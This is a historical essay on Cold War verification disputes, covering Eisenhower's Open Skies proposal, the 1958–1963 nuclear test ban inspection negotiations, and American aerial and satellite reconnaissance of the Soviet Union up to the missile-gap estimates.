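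Moscow would still have learned something from the exchange. The Soviet officers who had toured Texas without obtaining a picture of Carswell Air Force Base could have had as many as they liked, and Soviet planners would have learned things from the order of battle that they could not get from newspapers. Senator William Knowland worried that hundreds of Soviet aircraft, supposedly on peaceful reconnaissance over the United States, could all drop nuclear bombs at the same moment, and Dulles had to explain that relatively few aircraft would be involved. Stassen and Eisenhower also made clear to the Council that the exchange excluded the designs of nuclear weapons, the kind of secret on which the United States had most to lose.

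When Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson told the Joint Chiefs to work out the details, he asked them to consider both protecting the United States from surprise attack and the chance of obtaining other information of great intelligence value. The president did not mention the second purpose in his speech.

American ignorance of Soviet forces was also a practical obstacle to other agreements. In April 1957, when officials were discussing a first cut of 10 per cent in armaments, Dulles asked how anyone could calculate 10 per cent without prior information about the Soviet total. Stassen answered, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957), that each side would report its holdings in the third month after the treaty took effect, and inspectors would check the reports over the remaining nine months of the first year. The American delegation had the same problem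 with a Soviet proposal for a 15 per cent cut with only partial inspection. In a paper among the State Department records, it conceded that it could not say what 15 per cent would represent because it did not know the precise amounts of Soviet armament.

### Why photographs would have helped the stronger side

The strategic case for refusing was that the United States had more bombs and bombers than the Soviet Union and mainly lacked knowledge of where to send them. SIPRI explained that in 1955 the United States already had the weapons for a counterforce attack, which would target the other side's nuclear forces before they could be used. But American planners could not be confident of escaping massive retaliation because they lacked accurate and complete data on their targets. The Strategic Air Command's target list was growing fast, partly because poor intelligence encouraged "creative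 guesswork", according to a study that SIPRI quoted.

Photographs would have replaced the guesses. An analyst can see from a picture of an airfield whether bombers are gathering there, which is useful as warning for perhaps a few hours or days. The picture also shows exactly where the airfield is, which stays useful to an attacker for years. So even if both countries had flown the same number of missions, the information would have been more useful to the country with enough bombers to act on it.

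Dulles gave the Council an argument on 28 July that supports this point, although he was defending open skies. He said that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain that retaliation would not destroy it, and that open skies would prevent war by making surprise impossible. But a country that found all its enemy's bombers would also be more certain of escaping retaliation. The Soviet Union had fewer bombers, hidden somewhere in a very large country, and American uncertainty about where they were gave Moscow some protection.

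Soviet observers would also have been watching American bomber bases, and they might have raised the alarm in time, because a bomber flying from the United States needed many hours to reach its target. However, American bombers also used much closer bases in Britain and Morocco, which Eisenhower's offer did not cover.

None of this requires Eisenhower to have been planning an attack, and Khrushchev told him that he believed in his sincerity. Soviet planners had to consider what a later president might do with the photographs. SIPRI's conclusion was conditional: with good intentions on both sides the plan would have reduced fear, but in a hostile atmosphere, with forces so unequal, it could have been dangerous to the weaker party. The evidence for this is mostly American, and it establishes what the photographs would have been worth more firmly than it establishes why Khrushchev said no. But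 the Soviet government did make the argument itself. In August 1957 it told the UN subcommittee that American and NATO commanders wanted aerial surveys to locate its most important industrial and communications centres, and that the real purpose was to prepare an aggressive war. (By the time the idea returned in the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, the two countries' forces were much closer to equal.)

### No reductions, no foreign bases, too much land

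The main Soviet complaint in public was that Open Skies would not reduce armaments. At a meeting of foreign ministers in October 1955, Vyacheslav Molotov was willing to accept aerial photography, but only in the final stage of an agreement that cut armaments and eliminated atomic weapons. The two sides had argued before about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Eisenhower answered that inspection would ease tension and so make reductions possible. Paul Martin of Canada, the first country to endorse the plan officially, told the UN Disarmament Commission that "a partial answer is better than no answer at all".

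Moscow had some reason to doubt that the reductions would come. Stassen had advised Washington in May to stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. Dulles told the Council after Geneva that the American delegation had managed to keep a ban on the bomb out of the conference's closing directive without the public noticing, although Britain and France had felt unable to oppose the ban. Eisenhower promised in his speech to cut armaments once inspectors had proved their methods, but he also said that no such method existed for nuclear weapons.

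On 19 September, Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower that he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but thought that all states should submit it to an international control body. He also objected that the American plan omitted forces and installations outside the two countries' own territory. This was a fair criticism, since the Soviet Union had troops in Eastern Europe but the United States had far more to hide abroad, including bomber bases. The United States partly met it on 7 October by offering to extend aerial inspection to other countries, which would have included American bases overseas, but the Soviet Union did not accept.

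In early August Bulganin had also told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography could not give the expected results because both countries were so large that anyone could conceal anything in them. Photographs that show nothing are no use to spies, so this complaint is easier to reconcile with the charge of espionage if the two concern different objects. A runway long enough for bombers is far harder to hide from an aircraft than a few dozen bombs, so photographs might be excellent for choosing targets but poor for proving that a country had disarmed. Bulganin did not draw this distinction, though, and he may simply have been using whatever argument was available.

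The United States responded by proposing to combine aircraft with people on the ground. Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin on 11 October that he would accept the Soviet proposal for inspection teams at key points, which the August outline already included. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* conceded that aerial photography had limits, but argued that without it no one could be sure that the other side was not building new airfields or missile platforms. That is a good reason for wanting photographs, but these are also the kinds of sites that an attacker would most want to find.

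### The UN vote and the 1956 test area

The United States campaigned for the plan that autumn, with an exhibition in New York to show how it would work. On 16 December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give the plan priority in the disarmament talks. The resolution gave the same priority to Bulganin's ground posts, but the Soviet bloc voted against it, arguing that disarmament had to come first. Khrushchev publicly rejected Open Skies before the end of the month.

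The vote put the Soviet Union in an awkward position but changed little else. Most of the 56 governments risked nothing by it, because Soviet and American aircraft would not fly over them.

Early in 1956 the United States made a smaller offer. Each side would set aside an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles, about the size of West Virginia, for trying out aerial and ground inspection. The area would contain a naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit, but nothing sensitive. Inspectors would have learned almost nothing of use to a bomber crew, so the charge of espionage hardly applied. Gromyko still objected, telling the subcommittee in April that the American paper was all about control and separated control from any practical measure of disarmament. His response suggests that the demand for reductions first was more than a cover for fear of spies. Soviet leaders may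 also have wanted to avoid a harmless first step that would make the next one harder to refuse.

### Arguments over zones, 1956–1957

The Soviet position changed in November 1956, when Bulganin sent Eisenhower a declaration that his government would consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The western edge of the Soviet Union was roughly 800 kilometres east of the border between the two Germanies, so flights on that side would mostly have photographed the territory of Soviet allies.

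Both sides then proposed limited inspection zones. In April 1957 the United States proposed a European zone between 5 and 30 degrees east, running from 45 degrees north to the pole, and another covering Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East. Moscow objected that the European zone covered more Warsaw Pact territory than NATO territory. It suggested moving that zone and enlarging the other, so that inspectors would see 7,129,000 square kilometres of the Soviet Union and 7,063,000 of the United States.

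These figures are within 1 per cent of each other, but they did not settle whether the exchange was fair, because each government measured fairness by what it most wanted to see. In the American view, Soviet territory with few bases or factories was worth less to American inspectors than the same area of the United States was to Soviet ones. The CIA's *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April* (1957) records that officials preparing Stassen's instructions asked the agency which areas would be more equitable from an intelligence viewpoint. Stassen told the National Security Council in May that he had been guided by studies of where a surprise attack on the United States might come from, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

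Stassen thought in April that the Soviet leaders were ready for more inspection than before but were unsure how much their system could stand. He thought they saw dangers to the regime in opening it up and worried about public resistance in East Germany and Poland. A government that keeps foreigners away from its citizens has more to fear from inspectors than the loss of military secrets. If he was right, Moscow would have had a reason to refuse even if the two countries had had equal numbers of bombers.

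On 2 August Dulles made a larger offer on behalf of the four Western powers. They would open the whole of the continental United States, Alaska and Canada in return for the whole of the Soviet Union or, if Moscow preferred, only the territory north of the Arctic Circle. Either choice had to come with a zone in Europe. On 27 August the Soviet Union called this a trick, saying that flights over the barren Arctic would yield nothing useful and flights over the rest would serve an aggressor. Two days later the Western powers made agreement harder still by declaring their disarmament package inseparable. The subcommittee ended its 1957 meetings without a date for the next one, and in May 1958 the Soviet Union vetoed an American Security Council resolution for an Arctic zone.

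### A remedy, a test or an instrument of power

The case that Eisenhower was sincere rests largely on what officials said in private. SIPRI found solid documentary evidence that people at the highest levels of the US government feared a Soviet surprise attack. At the Council meeting of 28 July, Eisenhower said that the purpose was to end the possibility of massive surprise attack, and he wanted to keep pushing the proposal even if that meant accepting some Soviet ideas about inspection. Dulles warned the same meeting against treating it as a propaganda stunt. The Joint Chiefs then worked out how many squadrons the scheme would need. This suggests that the offer was serious, but only weakly, because a detailed plan was also good publicity. The Deputy Secretary of Defense forwarded the August version with the comment that a proposal based on it would convince the world of the president's sincerity.

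There is just as much evidence that officials saw advantages in a refusal. The Quantico panel had wanted a test, and Dulles hoped the surprise would deprive Moscow's "ban the bomb" slogan of its propaganda value. After Geneva he was pleased that the conference had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. At home, the offer brought Eisenhower some of the highest approval ratings of his presidency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty*. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, praised it for separating warmongers from peacemakers. SIPRI reported that many people believed the Americans knew Moscow would refuse.

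These motives were compatible. If Khrushchev accepted, the United States would get information it badly wanted, and if he refused, he would look like the obstacle to peace. Eisenhower could sincerely want him to accept and still have little to fear from a refusal. However, the proposal was a poor test of Soviet intentions. A government planning an attack would have refused it, but so would a government that wanted disarmament and had fewer bombers than its rival. Washington could therefore learn little from the refusal about which kind of government it was facing, although the panel had intended to base a large military programme on the result.

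The political scientist James Marquardt sees such offers as part of a longer pattern, in which American statesmen have sought an international system, dominated by the United States, that encourages other states to be open about their internal affairs. He argues that calls for military transparency in particular have served to discipline rivals, and so have added to the tension they were supposed to relieve. In his account, openness and transparency had the same strategic goal of preserving American preponderance.

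Some of the record from these years supports him. Stassen's list of American objectives in April 1957 included beginning to open up the Soviet Union, along with preventing surprise attack and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Dulles had favoured Stassen's original freeze partly because it would preserve American atomic superiority. The United States also largely met the standard of openness it was proposing already, so the same rule would have required Moscow to give up much more secrecy.

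The claim about added tension fits the evidence less well. The Soviet reply of August 1957 was angry, but nine months earlier Moscow had offered to discuss aerial photography in Europe, which it had refused to do in 1955. The Americans most concerned with military strength did not always press for inspection either. In June 1955 the Joint Chiefs opposed Stassen's plan as a danger to American security. Marquardt's thesis best explains why Washington had so little to lose by making the offer. It explains less well why Eisenhower wanted the photographs enough to send U-2 aircraft, from July 1956, to take them without Soviet consent.

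## 1958–1963: The dispute over inspections in the nuclear test ban talks

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union had argued about inspection for twelve years without agreeing on what to inspect. A ban on nuclear tests looked more manageable than disarmament, because neither side would have to give up a weapon or reveal where it kept its bombers. People in many countries also wanted a ban because they feared the fallout from atmospheric tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 of these tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive (2003).

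Other countries could detect most of these tests without anyone's permission. The wind carried radioactive debris across borders, and instruments thousands of kilometres away picked up the pressure wave. An underground test was harder to detect. If the hole was deep enough, no debris escaped and the only sign abroad was a tremor. The Soviet Union has many earthquakes, and on a distant seismograph a small one could look much like a small explosion. Someone might have to visit the site to find out which it was.

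### The Conference of Experts

In principle, a seismologist can tell an explosion from an earthquake by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. But this first movement is often faint, and at long distances background noise can hide it.

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva, at what became known as the Conference of Experts, to work out how to monitor a ban. They proposed a network of 170 control posts, mostly in Eurasia and North America, which would record ground tremors, sound waves and electromagnetic signals and collect samples of air. They thought the network could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb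 was about 15.)

The scientists left unclear who would work at the posts and how an international organisation would decide whether a tremor needed a visit. Still, their report encouraged Eisenhower enough that on 22 August, the day after they finished, he offered to halt testing for a year. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March. All three nuclear powers rushed through last tests, and on 31 October their diplomats began negotiating a permanent ban.

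The United States at first wanted the right to inspect any tremor that nobody could identify. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection and monitoring posts staffed mainly by the host country. The American delegation pointed out that an inspection was worth little if the country under suspicion could veto it.

### New data and very large holes

Hardtack II, one of the last-minute American test series, included underground explosions whose signals were harder to interpret than the experts had expected. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, which covers the State Department's records for 1958–1960, the smallest explosion the network could detect with confidence rose from five kilotons to 20. Air Force analysts also concluded that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had assumed, leaving many more suspicious tremors to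 investigate.

The United States announced this on 5 January 1959. Dulles feared that Moscow would see the announcement as a breach of faith, and the Soviet delegation called it a diversion and refused to reopen the technical questions. The Soviets were partly right about the science, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet delegates challenged the figures, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. American secrecy therefore caused much of the harm in this case. Soviet seismologists presumably knew more about earthquakes in their own country, but American officials would not trust their figures.

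Then Albert Latter, a scientist at the Rand Corporation, worked out how to muffle an underground explosion. A bomb in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and shakes it hard. If the bomb goes off in a big enough cavity, the hot gas has room to expand and pushes on the walls much more gently, so less of the energy turns into seismic waves. In theory this could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton test look like a half-kiloton one.

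The practical difficulty was digging a large enough cavity. Robert Bacher, a physicist who led a government study of the problem in 1959, reported that a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere some 124 metres across. He estimated the cost at $2–4 million. He doubted that anyone would dig one, but he could not fault the theory. By December, Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought such a cavity would be much easier to make than people had supposed. He also reported that Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private but denied it in public.

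In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors a year at least as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. That figure came from the mistaken earthquake data. Kistiakowsky said that unless inspectors visited the site of every one, they had a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

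In February 1960 the United States therefore proposed to ban only underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of at least 4.75, equivalent to a yield of roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted in March, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests while their scientists studied the problem together. The leaders meant to settle the length of that pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

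### From twenty inspections to seven

A yearly quota of inspections was meant to get around the veto. Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower in May 1959 that if they agreed on a number beforehand, nobody would have to vote on each visit. He suggested that the number need not be large, since the mere possibility of inspection would have a sobering effect. American officials were then talking about 100 visits a year, and John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, thought even that was not quite enough.

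A year later they settled on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the 4.75 threshold, or about 20 visits by their estimate. The later offers appear in the archive's documents, Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), and a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

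| Date | American and British request (visits a year) | Soviet offer (visits a year) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| August 1962 | fewer than 12 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | no figure | none |

In December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union again offered two or three inspections, partly because of a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Washington would accept between two and four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and an aide who was present supported him. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean had also said that only two of these would have to be in areas without earthquakes, which may be where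 the smaller number came from.

Each leader thought he had made the larger concession. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) pointed out that the United States had come down from 12–20 inspections and said he had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move. Khrushchev, who had started from zero, replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three visits solely to reach agreement. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not offer any more.

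Kennedy had already authorised William Foster, the head of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to settle for five. In April the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, held in Papers Past, described a Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The letter that Kennedy and Macmillan sent that month raised the idea of a quota covering several years but gave no such figure.

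### Sites, search areas and inspectors

Agreeing on a quota of five or six inspections would not have been enough for a treaty, because the two sides still disagreed about what an inspection was. Under the Western drafts, the United States or Britain would choose which unidentified tremors to inspect in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union would choose which to inspect in their territory. Readings from a country's own seismographs could make a tremor there eligible for inspection but could not make it ineligible, because a government that had tested a bomb could have produced a false record showing an earthquake.

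Khrushchev wanted to confine inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that unexplained tremors were most suspicious where earthquakes were rare. He admitted that such a tremor might occur near a secret defence installation, but thought the two sides could find a way to handle that.

Inspectors also needed a wide area to search, because a seismograph gives only an approximate location. The Western draft of 1961 would have let them search 200 square kilometres, or 500 in some cases. A circle of 500 square kilometres has a radius of about 13 kilometres, and inspectors might have to find the top of a borehole within it. The United States and Britain wanted a larger area, so they left the figure blank in their draft of August 1962.

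The 1961 draft also required that inspectors in the Soviet Union come from the other nuclear side. In 1962 the Western powers dropped this requirement and let the head of the international staff choose anyone except citizens of the country under inspection. Jacobson and Stein saw this as a sign that the West had come to trust neutral countries more. The change did not satisfy Moscow, which in 1961 had objected to a single administrator and wanted three people to run the organisation jointly.

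The control posts became less contentious over time. The West reduced the number it wanted on Soviet territory from 22 to 19 and then to a handful. (One American estimate had put the cost of the 22 at one to five billion dollars.) By 1962 the West was willing to let Soviet staff run the posts under international observers. The Soviet Union offered three unmanned stations, known as black boxes. Kennedy wanted more of them, placed inside the main earthquake zones, near Kamchatka and Tashkent. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three.

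That month the two sides met ten times in New York and Washington. The Soviet delegates provided a list of 73 permanent seismic stations in their country, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks, but they would not explain how they thought inspections should work. They wanted to agree on the number of inspections first and expected the rest to follow easily. The Americans and British did not want to commit to a number until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do. The Western case seems stronger here, since three thorough inspections might have been worth more than seven poor ones.

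### How many inspections were enough

American negotiators said the number of inspections was a technical question, while Soviet negotiators said it was political. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which draws lessons from the dispute for agreements on AI, treats both the American figure of seven and the Soviet figure of three as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept.

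Suppose that 60 unexplained tremors in a year included ten secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would have given them a 43 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits a 74 per cent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would have been 5 and 12 per cent. Real inspectors would have had intelligence reports to guide them, but they might also have searched the right area and found nothing. Brown thought in 1959 that an inspection had very little chance of success.

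Seismologists can supply figures like these, but they cannot say whether a 43 per cent risk of exposure would have stopped Khrushchev from testing. In 1959 Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as Secretary of State, told his colleagues that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". McCone called this a new concept and did not like it. SIPRI reported that a growing number of American experts came to believe that even three visits would deter cheating.

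The American figures had some technical basis. In August 1962 Dean estimated that the Soviet Union would have 50 to 75 unidentified tremors a year, so a quota of eight to ten visits would have covered between a tenth and a fifth of them. The earlier request for 12 to 20 visits had a weaker basis. Washington made it when it thought there were perhaps 60 to 100 unidentified Soviet tremors above the threshold. Vela, an American research programme on detecting tests, then found that there were probably 10 to 15, so the same quota could have covered all of them.

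Seven inspections instead of three would also have done little to catch tests that no instrument recorded, because inspectors could visit only the tremors they knew about. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee in 1962 that under the new Western plan the Soviet Union could explode two or three kilotons in loose sediment, and well over ten in a large cavity, with some confidence of escaping detection. He thought a country could study most of the important scientific principles with tests below three kilotons.

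### Spies and secret tests

Khrushchev said that the Western scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments that wanted to send spies into the Soviet Union. He had some grounds for this, since Eisenhower had privately stressed in early 1959 how important it was to get "qualified observers" into the country. The National Security Archive concludes that the hope of opening up Soviet society significantly influenced American policy on inspection. Khrushchev also had something to hide, as he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

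Seven visits would probably have revealed little about this, however. If each had covered 500 square kilometres, inspectors would have seen 3,500 square kilometres a year, or about one part in 6,400 of Soviet territory, and only where tremors had occurred. Most of the unidentified tremors were around Kamchatka, in the far east. Kennedy also offered to accept reasonable precautions on the journey, as long as inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place. But a fairly harmless first step might have made the next one, perhaps concerning missiles, harder to refuse, as with the small test area that Washington had offered in 1956.

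In July 1963, Western negotiators offered safeguards against spying, but Khrushchev compared the offer to a cat's promise to leave the bacon alone. At the same meeting, he cheerfully revealed that Soviet intelligence had intercepted an American cable.

The American case rested on the difference between open and closed societies. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission argued in 1958 that a halt to testing would give the closed Soviet society an unfair advantage, because it could test in secret. An American president who wanted to cheat would have had to hide the tests from Congress, reporters and scientists who opposed testing, a difficulty that a Soviet leader did not face. In April 1961, during the voluntary halt, Kennedy's advisers wondered whether the Soviet Union was already cheating. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, could not tell them, and said that detecting a small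 test would be a matter of luck.

Equal quotas therefore had little appeal for Moscow, even though the United States had somewhat more unidentified tremors for inspectors to visit.

American openness could also embarrass American negotiators. In July 1962, as the Vela results were coming out, Dean reportedly said at Geneva airport that detection stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary. Washington sent him a correction the same day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on his remark. Soviet delegates soon cited the published Vela results as proof that inspection was unnecessary.

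### Counting proposals

Both sides changed their positions often. Allan Krass, who wrote the 1985 SIPRI study, used the Canadian count to compare their written proposals. Intrusive measures appeared in 91 per cent of the American proposals (20 of 22) and 67 per cent of the Soviet ones (six of nine), which he took as support for the common view that Americans cared more about inspection. The proposals with on-site inspection showed no clear trend for either country between 1960 and 1980.

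Krass warned that the count is weak evidence of sincerity. Some of the Soviet proposals were part of plans for general and complete disarmament, which had no chance of being adopted. On the American side, Nixon later told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that the demand would probably prevent such a ban.

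In January 1959 Dulles put the chance of Soviet agreement to American controls at less than one in a hundred, but he wanted to keep proposing a full ban so that Moscow would take the blame when the talks failed. In 1962 Kennedy considered supporting a British plan with fewer inspections, partly because he was fairly sure the Soviets would refuse it. Both proposals would look constructive in a table of proposals. Counting proposals also gives a demand for 20 visits the same weight as an offer of three, and it cannot show whether a government would have accepted its own terms if the other side had agreed.

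### Why there was no full ban

The LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified American government paper, gives the official explanation that a full treaty was impossible in 1963 because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over verifying an underground ban. This is true but incomplete, as the difference between five inspection visits and three was probably not the main obstacle.

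The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and more inspections would not have changed their minds. In April 1963 they told Secretary of Defense McNamara that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in nuclear weapons technology only through "an energetic test program in all environments". If they had testified against a full ban, the treaty would almost certainly have failed in the Senate, where conservatives of both parties already thought the administration's terms too weak. Foster was more hopeful, and Meisler (1963), in *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact*, quoted him in June as saying that it would be tough but that "we could get a treaty through the Senate". The final talks were a month away, however, so he was unlikely to say otherwise.

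The Soviet Union had its own reasons to hesitate. McNamara believed a full ban would favour the United States, which was ahead in making small, powerful weapons, and Soviet officials made the same point when they explained why they had resumed testing in 1961. Exempting underground tests also had a drawback for Moscow. Goodby, an American diplomat who worked on the talks, writes that Moscow expected the United States and Britain to have a technical advantage in such tests.

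So a full ban faced serious opposition in both capitals. But the Senate never had to decide on one, because Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections on 15 July 1963, the first day of the final talks in Moscow. Kennedy had been prepared to accept as few as five and risk a fight at home. Nothing in the American records suggests that Khrushchev would have accepted four, although Soviet records might show that he had considered it.

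### The treaty of 1963

The two sides got around the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan had made a similar offer in September 1961, days after the Soviet Union broke the voluntary halt in testing. In August 1962 the Western powers presented a draft that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans and required no inspectors or international organisation. Moscow rejected all three proposals. On 2 July 1963, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev accused the West of using inspection as a cover for spying and called for a ban covering the same three environments.

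After that the negotiators needed only ten days to agree on a text, which they initialled on 25 July. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country's territory, as the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. The Americans who drafted this rule wanted to stop anyone from covering a bomb with a little dirt and calling the test underground. The rule also meant that other countries could collect evidence of a violation with instruments outside the testing country.

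Even this treaty was not fully verifiable. Nitze had admitted in 1962 that the United States could not tell whether the Soviet Union was testing in deep space, and the first satellites built to detect such tests would not be ready until the autumn of 1963. The Senate approved the treaty anyway, by 80 votes to 19. Senators who had demanded near certainty about detecting small underground explosions were willing to accept less when the banned tests would be expensive and of doubtful use.

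The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, improve its monitoring of foreign tests and carry out an aggressive programme of underground tests.

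## 1956–1972: How American reconnaissance made a treaty without inspectors possible

The 1963 treaty needed no inspectors because the explosions it banned left traces abroad. A missile in a Soviet forest left no such trace, so it had to be seen directly. The United States asked for permission to look in 1955, but Moscow refused. Over the next seventeen years the Americans photographed the Soviet Union anyway, from balloons, aircraft and finally satellites, until they knew enough about Soviet missiles to sign a treaty limiting them.

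### Genetrix and the U-2

The United States was preparing to photograph Soviet territory before Moscow refused Eisenhower's Open Skies offer. According to the Office of the Historian, the State Department received a request on 28 June 1955, three weeks before Eisenhower made the offer at Geneva, to help with a secret balloon operation against the Soviet bloc. The Rand Corporation had designed the project, later named Genetrix, for the Air Force. Plastic balloons carrying cameras would leave Europe and drift east across Soviet territory. The Air Force had been working on the idea since 1946 and had launched over 500 test balloons by mid-1954.

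The real balloon launches began in January 1956, and the project ended after two months, following Soviet protests. The Americans recovered nearly fifty cameras and film capsules, according to Weapons and Warfare, but most of the balloons never made it across the Soviet Union. Nobody could steer them, so they photographed whatever they drifted over. The photographs might reveal an unknown factory, but planners could not use them to count the bombers at a particular airfield.

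The U-2, a CIA aircraft that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, had its greatest success in August 1957. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories published by the CIA, describe how a U-2 searching along a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed a missile test range in the distance, near Tyuratam. Three weeks later, Moscow announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. Within two days, another U-2 flew directly over the range.

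The CIA sent U-2s deep into the Soviet Union only 24 times in four years, and they missed most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have been deploying missiles. Each flight violated Soviet airspace. Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. Francis Gary Powers was on his way to photograph suspected missile bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya when the Soviet Union shot down his U-2 on 1 May 1960. If he had reached them and returned, he would probably have brought back the evidence that officials in Washington had been arguing about for three years.

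### Corona

Eisenhower had approved a photographic satellite, Corona, in February 1958. The early launches failed, but a test flight without a camera succeeded on 10 August 1960. The next satellite, launched a week later, returned a capsule with 20 pounds of film, which held more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined.

The satellite's pictures were much coarser than a U-2's, and the first set gave no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. The next successful mission, launched in December, photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk. By the summer of 1961, better pictures showed launch complexes under construction. The satellite's great advantage was its coverage. Analysts could compare suspected sites with the test range, whose layout they knew, and rule many of them out.

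### The missile gap

American officials had already misjudged Soviet bombers. Fred Kaplan, a journalist whose account Bird and Bird reprint, writes that American air attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers over Moscow on 13 July 1955. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and that hundreds more would follow. CIA economists then looked at photographs that the attachés had taken of individual aircraft through long lenses. The tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore building bombers in batches of five, and the Air Force had assumed ten. (Some analysts later wondered whether the same aircraft had flown past the attachés twice, but nobody has confirmed it.)

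The bomber forecast collapsed in late 1957, just as the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Kaplan, the estimators still believed that Moscow wanted about 500 weapons capable of reaching the United States, but now expected missiles instead of bombers. The fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States became known as the missile gap.

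In the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Howard Stoertz, one of the agency's Soviet specialists, reviews how the estimates changed. The table combines his review with figures from Bird and Bird.

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBM force around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | as many as 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
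| Later CIA research | 4 launchers |

In August 1960, US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The Army and Navy expected about 200, the director of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The actual number was 91. None of the agencies could positively identify any operational site apart from the test range.

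Self-interest explains some of this. A large Soviet missile force was the best argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. But the evidence was also hard to interpret. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a programme of 500 missiles would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and he could not understand why nobody had seen any sign of them. Most of his colleagues thought the U-2 had not flown over the right places. The Army's intelligence chief disagreed, arguing in a footnote to the August estimate that the absence of signs was itself evidence and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

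He was right, but he could not prove it. One photograph can show that a missile base exists, but showing that a country has no large missile force requires photographing every place where it might have put one. By September 1961 satellites had helped give analysts good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. The analysts also had some help from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, who told his American and British contacts that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs.

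The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) is the estimate that ended the controversy. It explains the small number by a Soviet decision, probably in 1958, to build only a few of the cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The Air Force dissented and held out for about 50 launchers. (The American Prospect (1994) credits an estimate from later in 1961 with finding only four ICBMs, but the September text gives 10 to 25.)

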